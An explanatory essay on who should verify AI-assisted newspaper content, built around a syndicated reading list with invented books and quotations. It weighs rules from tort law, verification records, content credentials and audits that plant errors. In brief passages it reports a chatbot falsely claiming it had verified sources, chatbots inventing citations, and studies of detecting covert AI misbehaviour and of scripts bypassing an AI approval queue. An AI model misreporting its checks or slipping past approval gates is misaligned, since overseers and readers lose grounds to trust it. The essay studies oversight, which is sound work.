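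Failing to find a source is weaker evidence against a quotation than against a book. A widely sold book should be in a catalogue, so its absence is good evidence that it doesn't exist, but most of what people say in interviews never appears online. A tool that flagged every quotation it couldn't find would flag most original reporting, while one that ignored those quotations would miss the most harmful fabrications.

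When there is no recording, someone has to ask Maes. An AI agent could save an editor time by finding an address and sending the message, but Maes still has to answer, and someone has to check that the answer comes from Maes. The fake Caroline Williams fooled Science by email alone, and a language model can now write such replies. The editor would do better to call a number from the university's staff directory than one supplied with the draft.

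## How should the duty to verify be divided?

Journalists, regulators and legal scholars have between them supplied at least five rules for deciding who should check a text:

- The publisher answers for everything it prints.
- The originator, such as a contractor working with a chatbot, must prove each claim.
- Whoever can check a claim most cheaply must check it.
- One named person with the power to stop publication owns the result.
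- Every stage checks everything.

None of them works well alone, but most can be combined, because they settle different things.

### The publisher answers for everything

IPSO, a British press regulator, says in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility for published content "always rests with the publisher". The Chicago Sun-Times took a similar position after the summer reading list when, according to PEN America, it pledged to bring all its licensed material up to its own journalistic standards.

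Readers deal only with the publisher. They can't see its contract with a syndicator, and they don't much care about it. In an apology quoted by Ragan, Melissa Bell, who runs the company that owns the Sun-Times, wrote that the paper became the "poster child" for what can go wrong with AI even though the section "wasn't our actual work". The publisher also chooses its suppliers and can always cut a claim.

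But both newspapers were already answerable to their readers in May 2025, and nobody at either one checked a library catalogue. The rule determines who is blamed for an error, but it doesn't assign anyone to look for errors before publication. It is also expensive, because every newspaper that buys a page has to pay for its own check.

### The originator must prove each claim

Magazines that require annotated drafts already follow a version of this rule, and Der Spiegel's commission wanted checkers to refuse drafts without marked sources. King Features applied the rule after the fact by dropping Marco Buscaglia. Northwestern University professor Edward Malthouse gives AI users similar advice: "You have to take responsibility for your content" (quoted in Center for Journalism Ethics, *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, 2026).

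The contractor is often the only person who knows whether a quotation came from an interview, a website or a chatbot, and the evidence gets harder to recover with each handoff.

But a careless contractor may not look for the evidence. PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* quotes Buscaglia's explanation, "I totally missed it". A contractor may also have too little at stake to make checking worth the effort. And a writer who wants to deceive can fabricate the evidence, as Stephen Glass did at The New Republic. Someone other than the originator therefore still has to open the sources, though having the originator supply them makes the check much faster.

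### Whoever can check most cheaply

This rule comes from accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. His retrospective paper *Neologisms Revisited* (Calabresi, 2005) lists the book's aims for accident law, starting with reducing the combined cost of accidents and safety measures. Under this approach, the loss should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented the accident most cheaply.

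Calabresi asked in a footnote why people treat a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving and not of walking. The reading list, similarly, was equally a cost of writing without sources and of printing without checking. One way to avoid that argument is to ask who could have prevented the problem at lower cost.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, explain that the rule fits when either of two parties could prevent the harm alone, so it is wasteful for both to take precautions. Their examples include two bystanders on opposite banks of a river where somebody is drowning, and a contract that one side could write more clearly or the other could read more carefully.

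An invented book title fits this description, but who can check with the least effort depends on the claim. The contractor can most easily say where a quotation came from. Looking up a book takes about the same effort for anyone, but a syndicator does it once for all its customers. The comparison also has to be based on effort per error caught, or the duty would go to whoever asks the chatbot to check its own list.

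Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find a flaw in the rule. The parties may not know which of them could prevent an accident most cheaply until a court decides afterward. Until then, whoever takes precautions pays the full cost but also lowers the other party's risk of liability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a syndicator and a newspaper each see an even chance that a court would hold them liable. A check costs 50 and prevents an expected loss of 70, so one of them should do it. But the check is worth only 35 to each of them, so neither does. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety". As with diffusion of responsibility, nobody checks, even if both parties calculate perfectly.

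The paper favours fines for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows, because a fine falls on one party alone, though it admits that its regulator is an ideal one. It also assumes that the parties can't agree beforehand, like two drivers about to collide. A syndicator and its customers have a contract, so they can agree before work begins which party can check each kind of claim at the lowest cost and name that party as the checker. Holding back part of a fee when evidence is missing would work like a fine.

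They can also share the cost. In the earlier example, verification that cost the syndicator 250 was worth 21 to each of 40 newspapers. A surcharge of 6.25 per newspaper would pay for it.

### One named person owns the result

*An Economic Rationale for the Legal Treatment of Omissions in Tort Law* (Harel and Jacob, 2002) gives the best argument for singling out one party. The total cost of an accident is fixed, so dividing it among more people leaves each of them with less reason to prevent it. In the earlier arithmetic, a check costing 20 was worth 70 to a stage that stood to lose 1,000. If four stages split that loss equally, the check is worth only 17.50 to each, so none of them does it. The paper quotes Alexander Hamilton, who thought concern for reputation weakens "when the infamy of a bad action is to be divided among a number".

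Harel and Jacob want the law to choose one person, or a few, to bear the duty, and to do so clearly and in advance. Sometimes the only reason for choosing someone is that they are easy to single out. This approach is meant to supplement the least-cost avoider rule by narrowing the choice when that rule picks out many people.

An April 2026 newsroom framework from Digital Rights Monitor applies the same idea by requiring every piece of content to have an accountable editor. The evidence for this idea is fairly encouraging. Agreeing beforehand who will act saves money in the volunteer's dilemma. A designated safety lead helped teams of AI agents a great deal on one task, but did almost nothing by itself on another.

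Naming one person to verify the summer section might not have prevented the Sun-Times's error. The circulation department chose the section and could have named one of its own managers, who would probably have signed off on it. Whoever is named needs to receive the pages in time and know how to check them.

Names can also be nearly meaningless. A company whose sites include VegOut and Space Daily said its bylines were those of real contributors who "take responsibility for that work", Press Gazette reports. But according to the technology site Futurism, some of those names appeared on an implausible number of stories per week.

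### Every stage checks everything

Mariotti, the former Sun-Times columnist, learned in journalism school that everyone should read everything before publication. People do notice different things. For example, a book blogger saw the problem with the reading list after two newspapers missed it. Independent checks can also remove errors quickly, as they did in Cymek's blind experiment.

However, more rounds of reading won't catch errors that can't be seen in the text itself, so reading can't replace verification. People who know that everyone else is checking may also check less, as in the monitoring experiments.

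Checkers' attention is also limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how people check AI-written software, cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on detecting covert misbehaviour. Passing selected cases to people improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. That setting was very different from publishing, but a newspaper that has every stage check the kite-flying tips will have less time to check the quotations.

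This is the hardest of the five to defend as a general rule. It makes sense for a damaging accusation, as long as the people checking it each use different evidence.

### Checking, disclosing and answering

After the scandal, Telander wrote, "Everybody blamed everybody on down the food chain". Part of the confusion goes away if one separates the duty to check a claim from the duty to disclose what nobody has checked, and both from liability to readers.

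Liability to readers should stay with the publisher, which can try to recover its losses from the supplier. The publisher may have a legal defence against paying damages, and human review may exempt it from labelling AI text under Article 50(4), but readers are still misled if the page is false.

The duty to check should go to the cheapest competent checker for each kind of claim, and a contract should name that checker.

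The person or AI system at each stage should have a duty to disclose what they did and did not check. Disclosure takes a minute and is hard to leave to a colleague, because only whoever did the work knows what was done. A contractor who writes "Maes quotation unconfirmed" has met this duty without phoning Piet Maes, the made-up historian from the earlier examples. But if disclosure were the only duty, everyone could admit to having checked nothing and pass the page along. A named owner should therefore have to deal with the open items before publication.

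### What a verification record contains

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes a way to track open items in scientific research. *Verification debt* is the checking that remains before anyone can rely on a claim, though the claim may well be true. Debt begins when somebody builds on an unchecked claim, so a claim in a rough draft creates none as long as everyone treats it as provisional. The syndicator would create debt by writing the headline "A historian's choice for summer" before anyone has reached Maes, because the headline depends on the unconfirmed quotation.

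To control this, Celik and Al-Hashimi set up *decision gates*. Before work passes a gate, someone has to settle each open item that the next step depends on, or an accountable person has to accept the risk explicitly. Each important item has a named reviewer, who must finish by a specified gate. The scheme also links claims that depend on one another, so if Maes denies the quotation, the editor can see that the headline has to be removed too.

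A verification record for a newspaper page could be a good deal simpler:

| Claim | Source | Method | Checker and date | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Tarrant wrote *The Herring Clerks*, 2019 | National library catalogue | Compared title, author and year with the entry | R. Haan, contractor, 3 March | Nothing |
| Piet Maes is a historian | University staff page | Compared name and post | R. Haan, contractor, 3 March | Whether the page is up to date |
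| Maes recommended the book in these words | Contractor's notes of a phone call | Rang the university's switchboard twice, no answer | T. Bright, syndicator, 10 March | The whole quotation |

The next person can see from the method column what to repeat and what nobody looked at. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a source supports a claim only once somebody has read it and found the evidence there, so listing a source isn't enough. They also separate a claim's origin from its support. A person's claim can be wrong, and a chatbot's can be reliable after an independent check.

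An entry in the last column should state what the next person should do. Kadir and colleagues use the term *handoff observability* for whether people can see what changed between stages, who had authority over it, and what a check covered. In the app-building system they studied, four attempts produced nothing usable, and the repair messages didn't translate the system's internal terms into changes a teacher could make. A newspaper editor would likewise find "Ask Maes to confirm the wording" more helpful than "Attribution field incomplete."

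Software can fill in much of the record, so people need to know when to step in. Eigner and colleagues reserve four moments for a human decision. For the supplement, an editor would first list the claims that need evidence and say what would count as proof. After the lookups, the editor would settle ambiguities, such as whether "2019" refers to the first edition or the paperback. The editor would then decide whether to correct, label or cut each mismatch, and finally accept or reject the finished page.

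These proposals have not been proven to work. Celik and Al-Hashimi wrote a commentary, and Eigner and colleagues say they haven't measured how much human time their method saves or adds.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

A full record could make the next checker lazy, as visible marks may have done in Cymek's image-search experiment. To avoid this, the syndicator could first show the second checker only the claim and the source, and reveal the first checker's conclusion only after the second checker has written down a result. If the two disagree, the named owner decides.

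Eigner and colleagues restrict their auditor in a similar way. The auditor receives the agreed claims, the original text and the finished checks, but not the reasoning of whoever produced the checks. It independently works out which check covers which claim, and treats any difference from the original account as something to investigate.

Revealing the first conclusion later is better than deleting it, because a correct conclusion is useful, as it was to the auditor in Arslan's simulation.

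A second checker who follows the contractor's link sees only what the contractor chose to show. Glass's notes had the same problem. For a few claims, preferably those where the writer could have produced the source, the second checker should therefore search for evidence without using the link.

Checkers may dislike being made to think before they accept an AI's answer. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, on *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people do this, for example by asking for their own answer first. These functions reduced overreliance on the AI, whereas explanations of its answers did not. However, participants gave the most effective functions the worst ratings.

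### What content credentials prove

A *content credential* is a signed statement about where a file came from and how people or programs edited it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program writes the statement, adds a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the result with a cryptographic key. Anyone who opens the file can recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches and the signature is valid, the content hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it.

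A credential could therefore prove that a page came from King Features and that nobody had altered it on the way to Chicago, but not that its contents were true. King Features could have attached a valid credential to the summer supplement with *Nightshade Market* still in it.

The list of edits is also only as reliable as the program that wrote it. A missing credential proves little, because screenshots and copied paragraphs usually don't include it. Jarmak describes the same weakness in labels on AI-written code, which can become separated from the code when programmers combine or copy changes.

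Still, knowing where something came from can prompt people to check it. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues that Jarmak cites, 28 software developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that code was machine-generated, they searched and verified more and repaired it better, although their workload increased. Jarmak thinks such labels may have less effect where nearly everything carries one. A syndicator could make a credential more useful by also signing the verification record, so that a newspaper could tell if anyone changed an entry after release.

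### Does a checking stage catch anything?

A publisher can test its checkers by planting errors. Someone other than the checker adds false claims to a draft, keeps a list of them, and before publication removes any the checker missed. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

Suppose an editor plants 20 errors, and the checker finds 14 of them along with 21 real ones. The estimated catch rate is 14/20, or 70%. If the real errors were as hard to find as the planted ones, the draft contained about 21/0.7 = 30 of them, so about nine remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between three and 25 real errors. Repeating the test narrows the range.

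The planted errors have to resemble the ones the publisher worries about, because a checker who finds every misspelled name may still miss every invented book. Planting errors may also improve the checking. In one of Cymek's experiments, people working with a partner stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance.

A sampled audit estimates how many errors get past the whole pipeline. An auditor picks claims at random from pages that have already passed and checks each against evidence. If the auditor samples 60 claims and all are correct, the error rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero.

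Random samples contain too few errors to test the checkers well. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A proportional sample of 100 would contain two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A publisher could instead sample quotations and accusations more heavily than gardening tips, and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate.

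It should also test whether the checker can stop work from going ahead. Jarmak built an approval queue that was supposed to hold an AI system's commands until a person approved them, but then found that scripts could bypass it because components were missing. A newspaper could test this by marking a page "hold" and seeing whether it still reaches the printer.

### Could a small newspaper afford it?

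In January 2026 The Capital Times, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, still had no settled AI policy and was studying other organisations' rules, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics. A newspaper in that position is unlikely to build a system of records and gates.

For syndicated pages, the syndicator would do most of the checking once and spread the cost over its customers, and the newspaper would spend a few minutes checking a sample. If a supplier refused to provide a record of its checks, the newspaper would at least learn something useful from the refusal.

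The objection is stronger for articles that a small newspaper itself drafts with AI, because no one else shares the cost of checking them. The newspaper could keep a short spreadsheet covering only names, quotations, cited works, figures and accusations, and cut whatever it can't confirm before the deadline. Other errors would get through. If even this is too expensive, the newspaper saved money with AI partly by skipping checks, and it hasn't found a cheaper way to produce a reliable article.

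### Will people fill in the record without checking?

Some people will claim to have verified their sources, and so will some chatbots. Press Gazette reports that Futurism found an April 2026 Space Daily article that opened with a chatbot's statement that it had "all the verified sources I need".

Jarmak attributes this kind of carelessness to the fact that approving something takes a click, while checking it takes work and the harm from a missed error seems remote. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people put more effort into checking an AI's output when checking was easier or when mistakes had worse consequences for them. By this reasoning, a record should link straight to the catalogue entry or to the right minute of the recording. It should also be short, because people who had to give a source for every minor detail would learn to paste in anything.

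The wording of the form matters too. Anyone can tick a box beside "Have you reviewed this?" without reviewing anything, so Jarmak recommends questions that people can answer only by pointing to evidence. For a novel, the form might ask for the publisher and the number of pages. A chatbot can invent those details, so somebody has to open a random sample of the entries, and the contractor should lose part of the fee if they don't match.

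### Will the named owner just take the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for systems they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had known about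 a clogging problem for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

An editor who receives 64 finished pages an hour before printing, with no record and no authority to delay them, would be in a similar position. Der Spiegel's checker, who often had to take the author's word, was nearly in that position. Buscaglia fits the idea less well because he had full control over his own draft, though none over whether anyone else would read it.

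This problem isn't rare where rules call for human oversight. Green, cited by Jarmak, compared 41 government policies on such oversight and concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions the policies gave them.

Jarmak's test for a responsible person is whether they have the authority, information, tools and time to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the organisation should provide it or give the responsibility to somebody who has all four. At a newspaper, the editor responsible for a licensed section would need the record, the supplier's phone number, at least a day, and the right to hold the section without asking the department that earns money from it. The company should remain liable to readers, so that naming an editor doesn't shift its losses to the editor.

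Counting how often each owner holds back a page would also help. An owner who has never done so may have excellent suppliers or may lack any real power to hold pages back, and a rehearsal could show which.

### The summer supplement again

Under these rules, the fifteen-book list would have gone through the following steps. The times are estimates that assume it takes about two minutes to look up a title and its author.

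| Stage | Duty | Minutes for the book list | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | Give a catalogue entry for every book, mark AI-drafted text, list anything unchecked | 30 | Finds no entry for ten books |
| Copy editor at King Features | Return copy that has no record; otherwise open three entries at random | 7 | 98% chance of finding a false title |
| Second checker at King Features | Look up all fifteen books without seeing the first results | 30 | Finds the ten, barring mistakes |
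| Named owner at King Features | Settle the open items, then release or hold the section | 5 | Holds the section |
| Named editor at each newspaper | Look up three books at random, and name the supplier on the page | 10 | 98% chance of finding a false title |

Five of the 15 books are real, so the chance that three titles picked at random are all real is 5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13, or about 2%. The chance that at least one is fake is therefore about 98%.

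Even if Buscaglia had acted exactly as he did and sent clean copy with no record, the copy editor would have returned it in about a minute. The missing record would have been reason enough, so the editor wouldn't have had to suspect AI or know anything about novels. The list would have stopped at the first handoff, at least six weeks before the Inquirer printed it.

He might instead have had the chatbot write the record as well, and the entries could then have looked complete. The copy editor would almost certainly have found the problem by opening three of them. If the copy editor had skipped that step, the second checker would have found the missing books. If King Features had done nothing, each newspaper would still have had a very good chance of finding the problem with the list in ten minutes.

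Checking the rest of the supplement would have taken much longer. If each of its 64 pages had four claims that needed evidence, and each claim took five minutes to check, the work would have taken 1,280 minutes, or about 21 hours. At the rates Borel found for fact-checkers in 2018, this would have cost roughly $600 to $725. King Features could have divided the cost among its customers, and even the full amount is tiny compared with what the Sun-Times alone may have charged its subscribers for the section.

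Quotations would have taken the longest to check. Buscaglia would have seen the empty source field beside Mark Ellison's words and looked for the link he thought he had. If he couldn't find it, the second checker could have emailed Ellison. There would have been no reply from "Dr. Jennifer Campos", the supposed professor of leisure studies, so her quotation would have stayed on the list of open items until the named owner cut it.
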